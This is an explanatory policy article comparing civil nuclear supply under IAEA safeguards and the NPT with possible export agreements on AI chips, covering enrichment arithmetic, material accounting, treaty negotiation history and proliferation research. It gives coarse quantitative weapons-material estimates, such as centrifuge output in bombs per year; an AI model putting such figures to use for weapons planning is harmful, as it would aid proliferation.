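# Civil nuclear cooperation in exchange for safeguards as a model for AI chip agreements

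## Reactors, AI chips and the idea of a conditional exchange

In civil nuclear cooperation, one state supplies another with reactors, fuel, equipment and training for peaceful purposes, mostly to generate electricity. Since the 1950s, suppliers have usually required the buyer to promise not to use what it receives to make weapons, and to let inspectors check. Writers on AI policy have proposed a similar bargain in which a state would get access to the specialised chips that train large AI models and, in return, accept limits that outsiders can verify. The most important state here is China, to which the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022.

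How far the comparison holds depends on details of both technologies. The nuclear ones come first, because without them the inspection rules look arbitrary.

### How a power programme makes weapon material

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only uranium-235 can keep a chain reaction going by itself. A neutron splits its nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. A power reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate and turns the heat it produces into electricity.

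Most of the fuel, though, is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting, it becomes uranium-239, which changes over hours and days into plutonium-239. Like uranium-235, plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore produces plutonium, whatever its owner intends. The physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) puts the yearly fuel of a large reactor at about 20,000 kg. The World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*, an industry source, says plutonium makes up as much as 1% of used fuel. These figures imply up to 200 kg of plutonium per reactor per year. An operator who wanted weapons would take the fuel out early. According to the US National Academies, the plutonium in fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor is almost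 pure plutonium-239, while heavier plutonium isotopes build up in fuel that stays longer.

This plutonium is mixed with leftover uranium and waste in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and nobody can use it until a reprocessing plant separates it. It can then go into new reactor fuel or a warhead.

Enrichment is the other route. The light-water reactors that dominate nuclear power today need uranium with about 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 93%. The same type of gas centrifuge can produce both. It spins uranium hexafluoride at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, so that the heavier molecules drift outwards and the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so operators chain hundreds or thousands together.

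Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). By Holdren's figures, a kilogram of 5% uranium takes 7.3 SWU and a kilogram of 93% uranium takes 202. But a country that already makes reactor fuel can feed that fuel back into its centrifuges. A kilogram of 93% uranium then requires 19.7 kg of the 5% material, which took about 144 SWU to make, and another 58 SWU of enrichment. This means 71% of the work needed for bomb material is already done when the uranium is ready for a power station. About 2,900 modern centrifuges keep one large reactor in fuel. By the same arithmetic, they could enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple gun-type bombs or about 30 implosion bombs, which need less uranium.

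The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists seven steps in the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining to reprocessing, and stresses that all seven belong to a peaceful programme. It identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the most threatening steps because either can yield fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium able to sustain a chain reaction), which is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Since peaceful programmes also enrich uranium, an inspector who finds a centrifuge hall needs to know where the uranium goes before concluding that it serves a weapons programme.

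### Inspection as bookkeeping

That job falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose Statute entered into force in July 1957. The exchange of help for inspection was part of the Agency's design from the start. Under the Statute, as the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) explains, the Agency promotes nuclear energy and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that help it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. States can also ask it to apply safeguards to deals they make among themselves.

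Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear items do not go into weapons. Comprehensive safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, while item-specific safeguards cover only named facilities and materials. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists India, Israel and Pakistan as having item-specific safeguards. China and the other four nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the IAEA into selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and may withdraw material from safeguards.

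In every case the method resembles an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has, how much, where it is and what it is used for. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the plant's records and with the material itself. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send small samples to IAEA laboratories.

To judge how large a discrepancy is worth investigating, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections, and they include an allowance for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation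 Studies, corrects the common mistake of reading them as the minimum for a bomb.

Safeguards depend on time as well as quantity, because material that a state could turn into bomb components faster needs more frequent checks. The IAEA estimates that a state with its other preparations complete would need 7 to 10 days to convert plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

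The central calculation is the material balance. Take an imaginary reprocessing plant that handles the spent fuel of four large reactors. It begins the year with 120 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships out 780 kg, so its books should show 140 kg. The staff clean out the equipment, measure everything on site and find 137 kg. The IAEA's term for the gap is material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock
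= (120 + 800 − 780) − 137 = 3 kg

No plant can measure liquids and powders perfectly, and some material always clings to pipes and filters. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation), which is 8 kg for the 800 kg that passed through this plant. The missing 3 kg is therefore unremarkable. Unfortunately, 8 kg is also one significant quantity. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss at least that large in about one year out of six, so an inspector who found one could not conclude from the accounts alone that plutonium had been stolen.

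This problem does not arise at a storage pond full of intact fuel assemblies. Inspectors count the assemblies, and the difference between their count and the records should be zero. Any other result calls for an investigation.

Seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not prevent them from doing so. Electronic seals record each opening and protect the record with cryptography. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the contents again. An IAEA tally in *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras and 14,066 days of field work, for a stock of more than 230,000 significant quantities of nuclear material. These methods cannot detect material that a state never declared, so inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and look for traces of work that does not match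 the declaration.

### AI chips and what they could report

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on a large amount of text or other data. Running a model means using it once it has been trained. Both require a huge amount of simple arithmetic, which AI chips do in parallel. The H100, made by the American firm Nvidia, has 80 billion transistors, and developers of leading models link hundreds or thousands of such chips with fast connections for a single training run.

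Governments that want to control AI have reasons to start with chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, gives three that don't apply to data or algorithms: large training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse chips to a buyer, and the number of operations performed is a rough measure of what a model can do.

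The United States used its power to withhold chips in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of those above set performance thresholds. It tightened the rules a year later. The Department gave mainly military reasons, saying that such chips, and the supercomputers built from them, help a country to design weapons and plan operations faster. The restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which print the finest circuits. The restrictions have had an effect because few companies can make leading chips. In 2023 those companies were TSMC in Taiwan, which was well ahead, followed by Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

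Washington has since licensed some sales to China, but a licence, like a ban, applies at the moment of sale. Ansari points out that the rules provide no way to verify who uses a chip afterwards, detect that a middleman has moved it to a third country, or stop a restricted customer from renting the same computing power over the internet. Governance features are meant to fill that gap. They are functions in or around an AI chip that let others check or limit its location or use, and some are much closer to working than others.

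Location verification is the most advanced. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version with strong protection against tampering still needs research and development.

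Limits on clustering would stop a buyer from joining many permitted chips into one large training system. In one proposal, chips would communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group, and at less than one gigabyte per second with anything outside it. Ansari rates this limit as speculative when it is built into the chip. It may also be becoming less effective, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading developers' models, so the limit might still slow a large project.

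Some software reports workload by analysing power draw and network traffic. It has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but in data centres whose operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would provide better evidence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. One estimate allows 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter and another four years for enough chips to carry it, a total of five and a half to eight years. This is a problem for an agreement between rivals, because the features in Ansari's survey that it would rely on most do not yet exist.

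Rivals would also have to trust the feature, and a Chinese buyer has good reason to suspect a monitoring circuit designed in America. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. They also suggest testing a random one in a thousand finished devices in detail, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. Neither measure would make a chip impossible to tamper with. Ansari argues that this isn't necessary and that the IAEA's seals are a better standard, because a state may be able to open a few chips in a laboratory but would find it much harder to open thousands without leaving traces.

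### The parts of the exchange

Any conditional exchange of this sort has six parts.

| Part | Civil nuclear supply | A possible chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A state that exports reactors and fuel | The United States, with allies that make chips and chipmaking machines |
| Recipient | A state that wants nuclear power | A state that wants advanced computing, above all China |
| Good supplied | Reactors, fuel, know-how | AI chips or chipmaking technology |
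| Limit accepted | No weapons use of the supplied items, or of any nuclear material | Limits on where chips go, how many work together, or what they do |
| Check | IAEA safeguards | Registries, governance features, visits to data centres |
| Penalty for breach | An end to supply, and action by the IAEA's Board of Governors | An end to supply, and perhaps remote disabling of chips |

The comparison with AI chips is weakest on the limit to be enforced. An IAEA inspector looks for missing kilograms of a known material. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, but a count does not reveal whether they are training a translation service or a weapons system. Governments have also not agreed on an amount of computing equivalent to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

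Chips that China makes itself are hard to cover, because an export condition binds only the buyer of an exported chip. When a Chinese firm designs a chip and a Chinese factory produces it for a Chinese data centre, no foreign supplier can build in a location check, enter the chip in a registry or threaten to withhold the next batch. Aarne and Petrie name the secret manufacture of powerful chips without the monitoring hardware as one way to defeat their scheme, and their remedy is oversight of production and a registry of chip factories. China would have to grant that oversight as a concession about its own industry, much as comprehensive safeguards cover the nuclear material that a state produces for itself. How much the gap matters depends on the quality of Chinese chips, and the assessments that Ansari collects differ. One places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key segments,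 while another describes domestic chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second is more accurate, American chips are worth less to China as a reward, and a growing share of its computing power lies outside any condition that an exporter could set.

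## The exchange written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When governments first exported reactors, their conditions covered only the exported items and material produced with them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that joined without nuclear weapons agreed to inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, including uranium they had mined and enriched at home. They expected help with nuclear energy in return, and governments still disagree about how much help the treaty requires.

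### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The United States first tried to keep dangerous nuclear technology out of the control of individual countries. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity and inspected the rest. The United States promised to surrender its own bombs, but only once inspectors were working in the Soviet Union and other countries with nuclear potential. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and refused. Congress was also sceptical (Bunn 2003, *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*), and also in 1946 it passed an Atomic Energy Act to keep the technology secret from other countries.

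Secrecy soon failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach, "Atoms for Peace", to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow such help, and the proposed agency became the IAEA.

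Under the IAEA's Statute, a state that wanted the Agency's help with a project had to let it examine the facility's design, demand records and send inspectors. If the state broke the terms, the Board of Governors could stop the assistance, ask for the material back and report the state to the Security Council. But these conditions covered only the assisted project, so a country that built a second reactor by itself did not have to let inspectors into it.

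The United States, followed by the Soviet Union, France and others, supplied research reactors around the world and trained people to run them. These reactors used highly enriched uranium, though usually less than a bomb needs. Bunn writes that support for controls grew as scientists in more countries learned about nuclear fission. Researchers have since used statistics to test whether this help encouraged weapons programmes.

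### Negotiating a balance

In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution that contained the core of the later treaty. Countries with nuclear weapons would not pass on the weapons or the information needed to make them, and other countries would not make or accept such weapons. Four years later the Assembly added that a treaty should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two groups. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the negotiations as co-chairs of an 18-nation committee in Geneva. They argued for years about American nuclear weapons in NATO countries before presenting identical drafts in August 1967.

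Many of the other governments thought the drafts were one-sided. Countries without nuclear weapons would renounce them and open their industries to inspectors, while the nuclear powers would keep their arsenals and face no compulsory inspection. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) describes three articles as compensation for this: Article IV on peaceful nuclear energy, Article V on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and Article VI on disarmament. Shaker had served on Egypt's delegation, so he was not neutral, but the principle of balance that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1965 supports his account.

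The compensation was not enough for India. It took an active part in the talks but refused to join, because China had built a bomb and India wanted to keep the option of building one too. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and Israel also refused to join.

### What a state gives up

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them.

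Article II contains the matching promises. A non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive nuclear explosives or control over them, may not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and may not seek or receive help in making them. The word "manufacture" is difficult to interpret, and the treaty does not define it. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in Geneva, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought forbidding only the last step would be too late, but nobody could sensibly police the thoughts of politicians or basic laboratory research. A 1965 Soviet draft would also have banned preparations for manufacture, but the final text does not.

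William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that the purpose of an activity mattered most in judging whether it broke Article II. A state would break the article by building a prototype bomb, or parts with no use except in a bomb, but not by enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme if the material was under safeguards. He added that safeguards would help allay suspicion but could not settle the question of compliance by themselves.

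This forbids only steps very high on Myrdal's ladder, and it obliges other governments to judge intentions. *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005), a US statement to that year's treaty conference, lists some of the evidence they might use: undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, and a nuclear programme that makes little sense for electricity but a great deal for weapons.

The first paragraph of Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its own territory or under its control elsewhere. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, so their safeguards agreements are voluntary.

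The second paragraph restricts exporters, including the nuclear-weapon states. No party may supply nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless that material will be under safeguards. The same rule applies to equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material. Exporters had to decide which equipment the rule covered, and a group of them, the Zangger Committee, published a list in 1974.

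The phrase "any non-nuclear-weapon state" includes countries outside the treaty. For more than twenty years, exporters generally took the paragraph to require safeguards only on what they supplied, so a country that had refused to sign could buy a reactor and keep its other facilities closed to inspectors. A country that had signed had to open all its facilities, which weakened the incentive to join. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the states that coordinate their nuclear export rules by consensus, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new supply.

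Egypt found another gap during the negotiations. Article II bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving help with a bomb, but it does not expressly bar it from giving such help to a country outside the treaty. The superpowers rejected an amendment, saying they would regard such help as a violation and that Article III would in any case require safeguards on the exports. The lawyer Mason Willrich, whom Shaker cites, replied that the export rule covers only supplies "for peaceful purposes". Read literally, the rule does not cover uranium sent openly for a bomb. Shaker considered the gap dangerous, although he reported no complaint of a breach of either article as of 1979.

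Article III also requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development, or international cooperation in peaceful nuclear work. Original members had to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force in March 1970, and bring them into force within 18 months of starting.

### Comprehensive safeguards and the surprise in Iraq

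IAEA members worked out the standard terms of these agreements in 1970 and 1971, and the Agency published them as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). Several West European governments refused to ratify the treaty until they were satisfied with the terms. Countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and about inspectors taking commercial secrets.

INFCIRC/153 sets the rules for the IAEA's audit of declared material and requires a state to provide the design of each facility. For routine inspections, the IAEA and the state agree in advance on "strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors can best measure or observe the flow of material. Inspectors normally go only to those points. The agreement also allows special inspections elsewhere when the IAEA cannot otherwise do its job, but the IAEA seldom asked to go beyond declared sites. A state may also withdraw material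 from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel.

Iraq was a treaty member with a safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they found an extensive secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. They also found that Iraq had tried to make a bomb using highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors.

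The two discoveries exposed different weaknesses. The reactor fuel was in the IAEA's accounts, so inspectors could have noticed it was missing at their next visit, though perhaps too late. The enrichment plants were not in the accounts, so even a correct count of every declared item would not have revealed them.

INFCIRC/153 already legally covered Iraq's hidden material, because it applies to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, not just what a state reports. The IAEA's Board confirmed in the 1990s that the Agency should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, but inspectors lacked the information and access to do so.

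The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and more access. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site where they are already working. They can take environmental samples, even far from any declared reactor. The state may still protect commercial or security secrets, as long as inspectors can resolve their questions another way.

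States had to accept the Protocol one by one, because its negotiators did not agree that the NPT made it compulsory. Bunn reports that by mid-2003, 81 of the 187 members had negotiated one and only 37 had given it final approval. More than 130 states have one in force today, but some with significant nuclear activities do not. Bunn suggests that some governments held back because the United States had itself rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, after promising to negotiate one in return for the NPT's extension in 1995. They also had little to gain, because the Protocol required more access and provided no further help in exchange.

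A chip agreement that relied on a list of declared data centres would face the same problem as safeguards in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors checked declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme. Experience with the NPT suggests that the parties should settle access to undeclared sites at the start, while each still has something to bargain with.

### What a state gets in return

Under the first of Article IV's two paragraphs, the treaty leaves untouched the "inalienable right" of its members to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. They must exercise this right "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". A state already had the right as part of its sovereignty before it joined, and the treaty recognises it without enlarging it. The wording protects a state that builds a reactor but does not require anyone else to sell it one.

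Promises to other countries come in the second paragraph, and these changed a good deal during the negotiations, as Shaker's record shows.

| Stage | Exchange | Contribution to other countries' programmes |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet drafts, August 1967 | A right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information | A right to contribute |
| Mexican proposal, September 1967 | The exchange covers scientific and technological information | States able to contribute have a "duty" to do so, according to their ability |
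| Revised drafts, January 1968 | Mexico's wording on information accepted | States able to do so "shall co-operate in contributing" |
| Final text, mid-1968 | All parties also "undertake to facilitate" the exchange, which now covers equipment and materials | The same, with consideration for the needs of developing areas |

Nigeria proposed the words "undertake to facilitate". Its delegate argued that a right to participate means little if nobody else has to take part. Italy, which had little coal or oil and depended on imported enriched uranium, wanted a firm assurance of supply. The treaty's reference to equipment and materials partly met this demand.

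Mexico was less successful. Its delegate called the proposed duty a true legal obligation, although he conceded that it was "imperfect and general" and would depend in practice on the will of the nuclear powers. The suppliers still objected. Canada feared an unrestricted obligation to grant every request, and Britain feared that countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The treaty instead used the weaker wording "shall co-operate in contributing". This obliges states to do something, but a government could satisfy it in many ways, for example by paying for cancer treatment through the IAEA.

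### What the right covers

Many developing countries regard Article IV as their side of a bargain. They have given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection, so in their view suppliers owe them access to the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. They objected to the first NSG guidelines, which the suppliers drew up in secret and without them in the 1970s. At Havana in 1979, the non-aligned countries condemned the suppliers' "monopolistic policies" and called for free access to nuclear technology.

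The 1968 record gives them some support. When the US representative presented the final wording to the General Assembly, he said it committed the nuclear powers, and anyone else able to contribute, to act. In the preamble to its resolution commending the treaty, the Assembly said that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and the equipment to process and produce it. That is very close to a promise of supply, but it is in the preamble of a resolution, and governments did not put similar words into the treaty when they had the chance.

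The rival view, which Ford set out for the United States in 2005, is that the treaty exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that everything in Article IV depends on this purpose. On this reading, "fullest possible" implies that some exchanges are not possible, so a supplier may refuse to supply any technology that it thinks would help a weapons programme, and has no duty to deal with any particular customer.

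Ford has the better case on supply. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) points out that several countries proposed amendments with explicit rights to fuel-cycle technology and obligations to supply fuel, and that the negotiators adopted none of them. US officials also said at the time that the treaty would not override their export laws or compel anyone to sell. The US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate in 1969 that it would keep deciding on cooperation case by case. Governments that joined could have known that the treaty did not oblige the US to supply them.

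Whether a state may enrich uranium it already has, using its own technology, is a separate question, and the record favours the developing countries. The treaty does not mention enrichment. In 1967 Switzerland stated that it understood "manufacture" to exclude enrichment and plutonium extraction for civil purposes, and asked the two superpowers to confirm this. Foster told the Senate much the same, and Goodman notes that American negotiators told other governments that the treaty did not prohibit safeguarded enrichment. He considers these statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text together. Ford said only that the treaty was silent on whether compliant states had a right to the full fuel cycle. He was right about the wording, but he left out what his own government had said when it was seeking support for the treaty.

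The right in Article IV has conditions. The article mentions only Articles I and II, but Article III also binds non-nuclear-weapon states, and the 2000 Review Conference referred to all three. Goodman argues that safeguards create a presumption that an activity is peaceful, and that a state loses this presumption if it diverts material or works in secret. Western governments later made this argument against Iran's enrichment programme.

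Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argues for a much stricter rule, under which the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy would not protect any activity that inspectors cannot safeguard effectively. In his view, that excludes enrichment and reprocessing, because a state could turn their products into a bomb before anyone had time to intervene. Measurement error at large plants adds to the problem, and he cites discrepancies in Japan and Britain. A state can also build up its stocks legally and then leave the treaty on three months' notice under Article X.

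Sokolski cites Article V as a precedent for changing the interpretation. It promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals. The clean-up turned out to cost more than the explosions could save, nobody applied for the service, and governments came to regard any nuclear explosion as a weapons test.

No country had to close anything when Article V fell out of use, which weakens the precedent. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all invested in enrichment and are unlikely to accept that the treaty never protected their plants. Sokolski acknowledges that these countries and the United States hold the broader view of the right. His technical point is harder to dismiss, because Foster's 1968 assurance applied to enrichment under safeguards and is worth much less if those safeguards cannot give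 timely warning.

President George W. Bush tried to avoid the legal argument in 2004 by offering reliable supplies of reactor fuel to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. According to Ford, more than 170 treaty members had already decided that they did not need these technologies. Even so, Australia, Canada, South Africa and Argentina were among those unwilling to renounce the right, and others suspected a plan to take it away. States evidently value an option even when they have no immediate plan to use it. If the United States offered China chips in return for a promise not to make its own, it would meet the same reluctance, and China is already making its own chips.

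Goodman regards these debates about rights as "both bitter and pointless", because practical cooperation has grown regardless. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, an increase about 50% greater than rising prices, population growth and new members can explain. Nuclear power has spread from six countries to 31. He finds little evidence that export controls have infringed the rights of developing countries. His figures show that treaty members received real help, but this does not resolve the complaint about enrichment, because most of the help was of kinds that suppliers were always willing to share.

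Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state accepts specific, verifiable duties in exchange for a general promise of cooperation, with no inspection of whether suppliers keep it. To get a particular reactor, the state has to find a government willing to license the sale and a company willing to build it. Most trade takes place under bilateral agreements, where the supplier can set its own terms, including conditions that the NPT does not contain.

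### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that failed to adopt one, after those in 2015 and 2022.

Article IV was on the agenda, and the war with Iran made it more contentious. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began a second military campaign in February 2026. Goodman had expected Iran to argue that the attacks violated its right to peaceful nuclear energy. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that early drafts contained long passages on Iran's breaches of safeguards and on the attacks. By the fourth draft, only one paragraph about Iran remained, in brackets to mark disagreement.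 It included a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The draft also kept broader language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put this draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. The US delegate said his government had been ready to accept it and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate accused the United States and its allies of violating their own obligation to disarm. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop focusing on regional conflicts, which had also deadlocked the previous two conferences.

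The draft document failed for reasons other than the dispute over Article IV. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that members expressed general support for peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards, and the draft had a section on peaceful uses. Adopting it probably would not have settled much. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes it as a very modest text that would have reaffirmed the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Before the conference, Goodman had predicted that members could agree on the right to nuclear energy only by quoting the treaty without elaboration. Article IV remains in force with its 1968 wording, and members will next have a chance to agree on its meaning at the 2031 review conference.

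## Whether civilian nuclear help has bought restraint

People who argue about whether this exchange works often mix up three claims. The first is that the offer of reactors and fuel persuades states to accept limits they would otherwise refuse. The second is that the help gives a state skills, equipment or material that it can use for a bomb. The third is that a state that relies on foreign suppliers for its electricity will avoid anything that might drive them away. All three can apply to one country at different times. India, for example, promised peaceful use to get a reactor, made bomb material in it, and then lost most of its suppliers.

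### The reactor behind India's 1974 test

India obtained the CIRUS research reactor from Canada in the late 1950s and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium instead of imported enriched fuel. The reactor was small, but Arms Control Today's *Reshaping the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal to Lessen the Nonproliferation Losses* estimates that it could make about 9 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity.

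No IAEA safeguards applied to CIRUS, so the suppliers had only India's promise to rely on. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and described the test as peaceful. Sokolski considers this a violation of India's pledges to both suppliers, and says other governments strongly suspected that the talk of peaceful explosions was a cover for weapons testing. The promise of "peaceful uses" left India room to argue that the test was allowed, since the NPT itself provided for peaceful nuclear explosions, and its ban on making the devices did not apply to India, which had not joined the treaty.

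CIRUS gave India the means for this test. It is harder to know whether India would have gone without a bomb if Canada had refused to supply the reactor. Homi Bhabha, who founded the Indian programme, wanted it to provide electricity and fissile material for weapons, so the interest in weapons did not come from the reactor. India later built a larger reactor, Dhruva, which can make about 23 kg of plutonium a year. Canadian and American help probably saved India years of work, but India might have built a bomb without it.

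The NPT's rule on exports had not prevented the test, because Canada had supplied CIRUS a decade before the treaty existed. The United States and other exporters responded to the test by founding the NSG. Its guidelines called for IAEA safeguards on exports and a commitment to peaceful use, and its members agreed in 1975 to hold back enrichment and reprocessing technology. The IAEA adopted a similar limit on its own assistance in 1977.

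The United States also tried to stop sales that other suppliers were planning. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology from abroad and justified it as part of an electricity programme. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States at least partly succeeded in each case in blocking the export or tightening the safeguards. From 1978 American law required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The NSG adopted the same condition in 1992 and waived it for India in 2008.

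India continued its nuclear weapons work after most suppliers cut it off. According to Arms Control Today, isolation reinforced India's existing preference for self-sufficiency, and the country tested weapons again in 1998.

### Does more help lead to more weapons programmes?

Researchers have compared many countries to find out whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

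Fuhrmann's explanation is that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper. Holdren had argued in 1983 that a country with a nuclear industry might build weapons after a provocation too small to justify starting a programme from nothing. This would explain why help and threats together are more dangerous than either alone. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

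A weakness of Fuhrmann's measure is that many of the agreements governments sign lead to very little. Miller counts more than twenty countries in the data, including Denmark, Peru and New Zealand, that signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. The measure is also cumulative, so an agreement signed in 1955 still counts in full in 1995.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, and Fuhrmann replied. One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a much narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, such as enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. He found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If the danger comes mainly from sensitive transfers, suppliers can sell ordinary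 reactors and refuse a short list of other things, which is roughly the NSG's policy, but if Fuhrmann is right, ordinary nuclear trade is risky too.

The IAEA also provides help through its technical cooperation programme. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the programme's projects from 1972 to 2000. Most had nothing to do with bombs, so they separated out those on uranium mining, fuel production and reactors. A typical country had 0.7 of these projects in a given year. In their model, raising that number by two standard deviations, to 4.1, increased the probability that the country was pursuing nuclear weapons that year about fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects added 12 percentage points to the probability.

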